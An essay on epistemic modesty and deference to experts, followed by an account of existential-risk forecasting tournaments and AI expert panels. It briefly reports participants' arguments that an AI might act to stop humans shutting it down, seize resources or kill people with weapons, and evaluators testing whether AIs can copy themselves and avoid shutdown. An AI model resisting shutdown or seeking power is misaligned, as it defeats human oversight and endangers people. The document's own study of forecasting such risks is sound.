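Sumner's own reading was more favourable to Yudkowsky. He thought Kuroda's policy did raise output for a time. Share prices rose as if investors expected faster growth, and unemployment fell well below its level in the 2006 boom. Growth also held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after the previous one, even though Japan's shrinking working-age population was slowing it. Sumner added that Paul Krugman, who holds very different views on monetary policy, also thought the policy had worked to some extent. But Sumner called the figure of "trillions of dollars" excessive, and noted that creating money does not change how much a country produces in the long run.

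One reader of the book pointed out that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States. In an economy producing about $5 trillion a year, that gap adds up to roughly $3.7 trillion over the 15 years. For tight money to have cost trillions in that period, it would therefore have to explain most of the gap, leaving little for regulation or anything else to explain.

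It is also unclear whether anyone tested Yudkowsky's remedy. Since inflation stayed low, he could say that the bank never loosened money enough. But even partly correcting such a large mistake should have had some visible effect. Suppose a partial correction would have produced a clear jump in growth half the time, and that without such a mistake a jump would have appeared one time in ten. Seeing no jump then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, which lowers a credence of 80% to 69%. Yudkowsky misread the data, and the jump that the book described would have had a ratio of 5 and raised the same credence to 95%.

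### The case for modesty

John's question is an example of what Yudkowsky calls modest epistemology. The software developer Hal Finney proposed an early version, "philosophical majoritarianism", on the blog Overcoming Bias in March 2007. In a passage quoted in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, Finney says humanity's average opinion is usually "a better and less biased guide to the truth" than his own judgment. He meant this as a default that a person should abandon only for very strong reasons.

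Most people reject majoritarianism, so it seems that a majoritarian should reject it too. Finney replied that we should expect people biased toward overconfidence to dislike it. One blogger, in *Believing in the Majority* (2007), thought Finney obviously didn't believe all of it and suspected he was posing a thought experiment.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives the best defence of the rule, but relies on the people best placed to judge rather than on all of humanity. Lewis argues that a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. For most questions, this means finding the relevant experts and believing what they agree on. If they disagree, one should have little confidence in any answer.

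The argument begins by giving peers' views equal weight, then extends this to a whole field. An outsider who knew only what each expert believed and how reliable each was would have no reason to favour a belief because of who held it. Lewis thinks each expert should treat her own belief the same way. On most subjects, an amateur is not a peer of the experts. Lewis compares the amateur's judgment to a sundial and the experts' to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns almost nothing more about the time from the sundial.

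An argument that seems decisive to an amateur may not persuade experts who already know it. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, because employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. A poll of 38 leading American economists, all of whom know this argument, found them fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would harm the employment of low-skilled workers. The student is therefore more likely to be missing something they know than to have refuted half the profession.

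New evidence is different, because the experts have not yet taken it into account. Lewis advises someone with such evidence to predict what the experts will think once they see it, and to discount that prediction because people overrate their own discoveries. If the dam specialist expects her new measurement to move the engineers from 5% to 60%, she should lower her own forecast from 99% to somewhat below 60%. If she publishes the measurement and they move only to 10%, she should conclude that it was weaker evidence than she thought.

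Lewis also describes a way to bet on such a prediction. The specialist and a sceptic could agree on an engineer to read her argument for a fee. The sceptic pays the fee if the engineer moves substantially toward her view, and she pays it otherwise. This would quickly test her belief that competent people reject her argument only because they haven't read it, though it would not show whether the dam will burst.

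### Whose opinion counts

Yudkowsky's first objection to modesty is that it gives no rule for choosing whom to defer to. One defender of modesty told him that people should think of their brains as receivers handed out at random, and that they have no reason to expect their own to be better than average. Yudkowsky asked why the man then didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he himself couldn't give the same answer to an interpretation of quantum mechanics that he thought was mistaken. Someone might defer only to leading scientists, most of whom don't believe in God, but a believer could equally defer only to priests.

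This objection works against the receiver argument and a simple head count, but Lewis is instead trying to estimate what a perfectly informed and unbiased reasoner would believe. If better-informed people lean further in one direction, he would move his estimate past the average in that direction. For example, he puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He gives the billions of believers much less weight than their number suggests, because most did not reach their belief independently. Most philosophers of religion are also believers, but people who already believe may be more likely to choose that subject. He does not go much closer to zero because some very capable and careful people believe.

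Lewis admits that those adjustments require a good deal of personal judgment. He gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than any existing explosive. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Choosing between them requires knowing that the question is really about physics. He suggests looking for less direct signs, such as whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or which group a third party with access to both believed. The American and German governments, for example, both acted as if the physicists might be right.

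He also accepts that such choices can let people reach the answer they wanted. The specialist can reduce that risk by splitting the question into parts, as well as by naming her experts in advance. In another of his examples, astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed on how much acceleration space travel required, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it. Similarly, the specialist could defer to geologists on how fast a crack widens and to hydrologists on how often floods come, then combine their answers herself.

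The blog essay *Epistemic modesty* describes another difficulty in making the rule precise. Any method of reasoning might be flawed, so a careful person lowers her confidence to allow for that. But that adjustment might also be flawed, so she lowers her confidence again, and so on. If she gives each step a 10% chance of being worthless and falls back to 50% in that case, a credence of 99% drops to 94%, then 90%, and eventually approaches 50%. If the later doubts are much smaller, with chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, her credence levels off at 94%.

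Small adjustments may not be enough, according to the essay, because meeting an equally capable person who confidently disagrees can require a very large one. But such a meeting provides new evidence, unlike repeating the same doubt. The problem is therefore less serious than it first appears, although the forecaster still has to judge for herself when to stop.

### What the deluded would say

Defenders of modesty often ask what would happen if a crackpot used the same excuse. Someone who says she can overrule the experts because she has studied probability and human bias sounds much like someone who says he can because God speaks to him, since both think their method is better than average.

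Yudkowsky replies that no rule can stop deluded people from misusing it. He compares this to a saying among programmers that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code. A crackpot who dislikes modesty will ignore it, so a rule of modesty restrains only people who were already willing to doubt themselves.

He also says that the rule discards evidence. Suppose that people are dreaming one third of the times they believe they are awake. If a person's only evidence were that she believed she was awake, she would have to put the chance that she was dreaming at one in three. But her experience while awake contains much more than that belief. Dreamers can't use this evidence correctly, but that is no reason for her to ignore it.

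This is a good argument against grouping people by one vague resemblance, but it helps a contrarian only if he has evidence that deluded people usually lack. Suppose one in 20 people who confidently contradict a field's experts is right. If 90% of those who are right and 80% of those who are wrong say they have studied human bias, saying so raises the chance of being right only from 5% to 5.6%. But if 60% of those who are right and only 5% of those who are wrong have made surprising predictions that came true, someone with such a record has a 39% chance of being right. A feeling that the answer is obvious is closer to a claim to have studied bias than to a record of successful predictions. A reader on Econlib (2017) wrote that the case for Sumner's school of economics seemed "so terribly obvious" to him, and that he had trouble with the fact that some very intelligent people were not persuaded.

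Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He once spent about two months writing a script for lessons on abandoning failing projects. His colleague Anna Salamon had advised improvising a class and seeing what happened, but he judged that he was more likely to be right. He was wrong, and the script failed. After that, he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. One reader objected that a modest person would have asked an experienced teacher rather than either of them.

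### Would anyone gain by correcting it?

Yudkowsky's main alternative to modesty is to ask whether an institution has reasons to be right. He starts with a joke about an economist who won't pick up a $20 note from the pavement because, if it were real, somebody would already have taken it. Five of the roughly 20 people Yudkowsky asked had found such a note, so an apparent opportunity can be real. But a note that has been lying for hours on the floor of a crowded station is probably fake or glued down.

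The short-term price of a large company's shares is like the note in the station. Thousands of well-equipped people are looking for mistakes in it. Anyone who finds one can trade on it for a profit without asking permission, and the trade helps to correct the price. Yudkowsky says he would distrust his own reasoning before he distrusted such a price.

The Bank of Japan's governors received no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could change the money supply. Investors who thought its policy was bad could not easily profit either, because share prices already reflected the policy. An error could therefore last for years even if many people knew about it. To decide whether to distrust a consensus, Yudkowsky asks whether the people who hold it, or anyone else able to change it, would gain by correcting it.

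Yudkowsky applied the same test to medicine. His wife had severe winter depression, and a small light box had not helped her. He guessed that much more light might, and saw little reason to assume that researchers had already tried it. So he spent about $600 on 130 bright bulbs. Her symptoms mostly disappeared the first winter and partly the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. A single patient without a comparison is weak evidence that the treatment works, and he did not expect it to work reliably for others. But he did not need to be confident to try it, because if he valued a cure at $20,000, a 3% chance of success was enough to justify spending $600.

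The incentive test shows how much to trust a consensus, but it does not show that the opposite view is right. Suppose a central bank's policy is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone knows whether the bank has kept it, and that the bank keeps a good policy 90% of the time. The table shows how likely the policy is to be good, given that the bank has kept it.

| How often the bank would keep a bad policy | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the policy is good |
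|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 48% |

Poor incentives make the bank's opinion weaker evidence, and at worst almost worthless. The bank's support for a policy counts substantially against it only if the bank prefers bad policies to good ones, which Lewis thinks is rare. For example, a drug company may care only about results that help it sell a drug, but it will get those results more easily if the drug works.

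A critic who has shown that the experts are biased must still answer Lewis's question, "How are you better?" If political loyalties distort the views of professional economists, they probably distort those of amateurs too, and the professionals still know more. Even if all the professionals are hopeless, well-informed people outside the profession may also reject the critic's view.

Yudkowsky had further evidence about Japan. He had seen some of the economists he read make correct predictions, and he found their reasoning sound as far as he could follow it. But this weakens his case against modesty, because a modest person could also have preferred economists with good records to a committee with poor incentives, without following the economists' argument. The book says that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank and that Japanese governments had pressed it to change. Yudkowsky was therefore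 choosing between two groups of experts, as a government minister has to when engineers disagree.

### One remembered success

Even if the case had turned out as Yudkowsky described it, a single success would be weak evidence of how often he should trust himself. A person who contradicts experts 20 times, with only a one-in-five chance of being right each time, still has a 99% chance of at least one success to write about. Someone with a one-in-two chance each time would almost certainly have one too, so a single success barely helps to distinguish the two people.

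Yudkowsky also recognises that selection affects which of his proposals get tested. Governments rarely adopt an outsider's proposals, and when they do, they usually choose those that already have the most support from established experts. His record in other disputes was mixed, and by his own account he had recently lost money to John in a bet on AI progress.

A fair count of a contrarian's successes, like a fair count of failed prophecies, would have to start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. Lewis offers only his impression that the people others praise as good contrarians are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not, and that some of them were probably just lucky. He likens them to venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail.

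A contrarian like this is worth listening to even when he is probably wrong. Suppose a field's consensus is normally wrong 5% of the time, but wrong in 30% of the cases where he attacks it. His attack should then raise an observer's credence that the consensus is wrong to 30%. That may well justify paying for an investigation, although the observer should still expect the consensus to turn out right. The contrarian has the same evidence about his own record and should draw the same conclusion.

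### Applying the test to both sides

The incentive test is most popular with outsiders, who use it to discount experts, but it applies equally to a small expert community whose alarming conclusion outsiders doubt. If the dam specialist works for an institute that exists to warn about dams, a colleague who showed that the risk was only 5% might lose his funding and friends. Her colleagues' agreement with her is then weak evidence, for the same reason that the Bank of Japan's confidence in its own policy was.

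Lewis made a related criticism of his audience, the effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to help others, and the rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings. He complained that members announced solutions to famously difficult problems without knowing the basics, yet deferred to a few leaders within the group. Such a group can look independent from outside while mostly repeating one eccentric opinion. He also noticed that specialists in several fields had separately called the group's work in their own field misguided or rudimentary. One could explain away each complaint alone, but when they come from unrelated fields, a fault in the group is the more likely explanation.

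The outside critics may have poor incentives too. An engineer who works for the dam's owner could lose his job by agreeing with the specialist. An engineer with no stake gains little by reading 300 pages of her analysis, and if he wrongly dismisses it, his mistake may go unnoticed for twenty years. A critic's opinion is worth more if he has read the analysis, can describe it accurately, and would damage his reputation somewhat by answering carelessly.

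When both sides have weak incentives, a minister can look for somebody who would lose money by being wrong in either direction. An insurer covering the town below the dam would lose customers if it charged too much and could face ruinous claims if it charged too little. The specialist's forecast amounts to a risk of about 21% a year, so an insurer that had studied the dam and charged only 1% of the town's value a year would evidently disagree with her. This method fails when a disaster would also destroy the insurer, because the insurer would never have to pay.

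### Private impressions and considered beliefs

A forecaster who defers to others can still have her own opinion of the evidence. In 2008 Rolf Nelson, a commenter on Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted name for what people believe before they take others' opinions into account. Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, wrote that this earlier belief is arguably the more helpful one to know. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* calls it an "independent impression" and contrasts it with an "all-things-considered belief", which may include deference to others.

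Lewis shows how mixing people's own impressions with opinions already adjusted for other people's views can distort a group's opinion. Adam's impression is that a claim has an 80% chance of being true, while Beatrice and Charlie each put it at 40%. The average of the three is 53%. If Beatrice hears Adam's figure first, moves halfway toward it, and reports 60%, Charlie averages 80%, 60% and his own 40% and gets 60%. Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times because half of Beatrice's report came from him. If she had reported her own impression, Charlie could have calculated the average correctly.

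A reader's comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty* separates out a further step, in which a forecaster allows for base rates and the chance that her model is wrong before she considers what anyone else thinks. The dam specialist's argument gives 99%, which she lowers to 83% to allow for a 20% chance that the argument is flawed. Then she learns that the engineers reject it. If they are three times as likely to reject a flawed argument as a sound one, her considered belief becomes 65%.

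She should give the minister all three figures. If she gives only the 65%, which already takes the engineers' view into account, and he averages it with their 5%, he gets 35% and counts them twice. Averaging their 5% with her own 83% counts them once and gives 44%. If she gives only the 99%, he can't tell whether she has allowed for any errors. Her considered belief, the 65%, is also useful to him because it shows how much weight she gives the engineers after talking to them, and it is the figure she would act on.

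Keeping the figures separate also protects research, because nobody would look for mistakes in a consensus that everyone had adopted. A researcher can accept 65% as the better estimate and still spend years developing the analysis that produced 83%. Lewis concedes that this may be psychologically difficult, and that people who make discoveries may often need to be overconfident.

Sumner, the economist whose judgment Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan's, recommends this division for economics. In a passage Lewis quotes, he says he should reach his conclusions independently of the consensus, because that is how he can nudge his profession toward the truth. But he also says that an economist with dictatorial power should carry out the policy that economists in general think best, even if he prefers another.

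## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: experts and skilled forecasters who did not converge

Sumner's advice to follow the consensus works only when there is a consensus. In 2022, specialists and skilled forecasters ("superforecasters") disagreed widely about how likely humanity was to survive the century. The Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together and rewarded them for persuading each other. After four months, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

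### How the tournament worked

Ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that reveal much about the long run. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was designed to work around both problems.

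The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses these two figures, but her tables list answers from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 she reports. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. Towards the end, each team wrote up its arguments and read what other teams had written.

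The institute could score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against actual outcomes. Participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize, so for later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which they gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closest predictions earned the best scores. The institute also awarded prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

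Reciprocal scoring measures how well someone predicts the crowd's forecasts, whether or not the crowd is right. A participant who thought everyone else was badly mistaken could still earn a top score by accurately predicting what they would say. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who score well on this measure also forecast near-term events well, but nobody knows whether this extends to events decades away.

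### The forecasts for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where their medians were as follows:

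| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimates of extinction risk were 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so in relative terms the two groups disagreed most about the near future. They disagreed less about how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For 2100, the experts' extinction estimate was 25% of their catastrophe estimate, compared with 18% for the superforecasters.

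Both groups were making extreme forecasts. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is one in a million, far beyond what any tournament record could support.

Waiting until 2100 will not settle the disagreement either, unless humanity goes extinct. Humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03, or about a tenth of a deciban. Scott Alexander makes the same point on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and adds that the participants were smart enough to know it.

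Most of the disagreement between the groups concerned what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do once it existed, rather than whether it would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, roughly meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the experts' odds to the superforecasters' fell only from 9 to 6. The comparison is rough, because the follow-up question asked about extinction from any cause.

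The arguments that Hadshar collected from the teams fit this reading. Those who gave low forecasts argued that people in remote places would be hard to kill, that an AI would gain little by trying, and that humans would resist strongly. Those who gave higher forecasts replied that an AI might act first to stop humans from shutting it down, or use up resources that people need to live. They added that it might need to succeed only once, and could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented.

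The two groups were much closer on what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. For the superforecasters, as with monitoring the dam, a small probability was enough to justify the precaution. The groups differed only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world spending nothing on any of these risks. In the final survey, superforecasters answered that question by putting nuclear weapons first and AI second.

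### Why so few people moved

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians, who ought to learn from each other's persistence. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for decades.

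As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. This is weak evidence, because anyone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only after it passes some threshold would show the same pattern. They also found that these participants overestimated how much AI risk other people would forecast. That is harder to explain in another way, and it suggests that the participants had mostly talked to people who agreed with them.

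The participants who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried than the rest. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% among AI experts and 0.088% among superforecasters. But the expert figure comes from only five people. Also, superforecasters scored better mainly because they predicted one another well, and they belong to a small community that has discussed forecasts for years.

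The way the tournament ran, rather than bias, may explain some of the failure to converge. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained that they had to argue in slow comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

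The experts may also have been less independent and less knowledgeable than the label "expert" suggests. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists had been discussing AI risk for years. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. In his account, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype.

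Participants did change their forecasts on some questions. The AI experts' median forecast for the computing cost of the largest AI experiment fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the discussions. A forecaster can check that sort of number against current prices and trends, but she cannot check the chance of extinction that way.

### Whether a reader should move

Alexander faced the dam specialist's problem when he read the results. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and could find no easy excuse for ignoring people who knew the subject or had excellent records. He eventually lowered his figure to 20–25%, which moved him between 27% and 43% of the way to the experts' 3%. People in experiments usually move about that far toward advice.

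He stopped there largely because of McCluskey's account. McCluskey reported superforecasters' arguments that Alexander had already heard and rejected. Under Christensen's Independence requirement, Alexander can't use that rejection as a reason to discount their views. He can take into account that many participants were new to the arguments and had to divide their attention among dozens of other subjects, because someone who thought AI risk was negligible could accept both points.

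### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The institute also surveyed the public and found that the form of the question could change the answer. When it asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

The second figure is 750,000 times smaller than the first. In terms of evidence, the gap is 59 decibans, compared with 33 between the dam specialist and her critics. No fact about the world had changed, so at least one of these medians, and perhaps both, does not measure a stable belief about extinction.

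The versions differed in both the number format and the examples, so the cause is unclear. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought percentages make people think of everyday chances between 1% and 99%, while odds make them think of lotteries. Another thought the examples of rare events mattered more, and suggested separating the effects by pairing percentages with rare examples and odds with common ones.

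An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected a much smaller effect on tournament participants, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even a sixth of the public's shift would be nearly 10 decibans, slightly more than the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction. The tournament's reading material could also have influenced participants, because it listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

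A critic who says a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance may therefore mean only that it is very unlikely. Before the dam specialist treats such a number as strong disagreement, she could ask the critic to compare the risk with a few familiar ones, some common and some rare, and see whether the estimate changes.

### Which group forecast better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the institute's September 2025 accuracy study. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below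 the median participant.

The two groups tied overall but differed on AI, which advanced faster than either expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
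| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes all resulted largely from the same rapid improvement in language models. If we treat them as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

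Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress in every technology they were asked about, and AI was the one that progressed fast.

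### "Defer to the better forecasters"

Anyone who follows Lewis's advice to defer will get little help from the study in choosing between the experts and the superforecasters, though the superforecasters look like the obvious choice. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk they forecast, and the most accurate quarter did not lean clearly toward either group.

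A correlation close to zero does not prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because with only 38 questions, luck accounts for part of anyone's score and would hide a modest relationship. Still, someone who hoped to learn the probability of extinction by copying the best forecasters would not know whether to raise or lower their own estimate.

The experts' better results on AI give a minister some reason to trust them about the speed of progress. But a superforecaster who fully accepted their view of that speed, and became certain of AGI by 2070, would move only to about 1%, according to the superforecasters' own conditional forecasts. The rest of the gap between the two groups depends on what AGI would do, which no benchmark result has tested.

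The minister can still combine the forecasts. In the tournament, the median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Averaging the two groups' probabilities of extinction from AI gives 1.7%, and averaging their log odds gives 1.1%. Neither method would correct an error that both groups made, such as underestimating AI.

Individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. A "no change" rule would be right about human extinction in every year before it occurred, so the rule's good score is no evidence that extinction is unlikely.

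The same difficulty now applies to AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that researchers now need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse. A minister who asked an AI forecaster about extinction would be relying on its record on other kinds of question, just as he would with a superforecaster.

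The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Searching for a crux

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive approach with fewer people. It recruited 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

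The Forecasting Research Institute reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. At the start, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale the concerned group moved only 5% of the way toward the sceptics, and the sceptics moved 3% of the way toward the concerned group. Many participants said their changes had not come from arguments made during the project.

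The main task was to find "cruxes", which are questions that events will answer fairly soon and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk this century. This is hard because a rational person's credence after learning an answer must, on average, equal her credence now. If she expected it to rise or fall, she should change it already. So if both sides agree on how likely each answer is, they expect the gap between them to stay the same on average. A question is likely to bring them closer only if they also disagree about how likely the answers are.

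Suppose the question is whether evaluators will find a dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030. A concerned participant whose forecast is 20% thinks a "yes" is 40% likely, and would move to 26% after a "yes" and 16% after a "no". A sceptic whose forecast is 0.12% thinks a "yes" is 20% likely, and would move to 0.4% after a "yes" and 0.05% after a "no". An observer who puts the chance of a "yes" at 30%, halfway between them, should expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink from 19.9 points to 18.8, or by about 5%. But if the answer is "yes", the gap will widen to almost 26 points, because the concerned participant's forecast will rise by more points than the sceptic's.

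One of the project's best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Answering that question should close the gap between the median pair of participants by about 1.2 points out of 22.7. The other top cruxes were about as strong. Commonly debated subjects, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were poor cruxes.

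The two groups also found different questions most useful. The concerned group's were about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems harmfully seeking power. Research that resolved one group's main uncertainty might therefore not change the other's views. Both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that much of the apparent agreement within each group was not independent.

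### What they still disagreed about

The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed that powerful AI was likely to come. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups were also fairly close on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

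The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. As with the famine forecasts, the choice of reference class strongly influenced the forecasts before anyone examined a detailed argument. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, and said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more.

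Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this last difference meant. One suspected special pleading if the concerned group trusted long arguments only about AI. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to argue at length, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened. A third accepted this but said it did not help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future usually fail, even when there is good reason to make them. He thought the group's failure to persuade capable people with strong records was a very strong sign that its argument wasn't good enough to overcome the poor record of such arguments.

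His point counts against someone at 99%, but as with the engineers, it matters how often the sceptics would reject a sound argument. Their distrust of long theoretical arguments suggests they might do so often, which would make their rejection weaker evidence.

The institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the claim that opened the group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Both sides can multiply correctly and still disagree, because a sceptic who thinks catastrophe requires a long series of steps will get a small probability of catastrophe, while someone who thinks survival requires such a series will get a large one.

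### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute then began asking a larger group the same kinds of questions repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people return, researchers can see who changes their mind as AI develops.

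In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 is that of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is that of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This cut the gap between the groups by about half. Superforecasters moved further in those nine months, as they watched AI improve, than during four months of argument in 2022, though the 2022 question was different.

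On some questions the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under a demanding definition. If that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Both groups also predicted that the longest software task AI could complete with an 80% success rate would reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

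The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), closed on 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI advances up to 2030.

| AI progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
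| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Panelists mostly agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would provoke protective measures before a catastrophe could happen.

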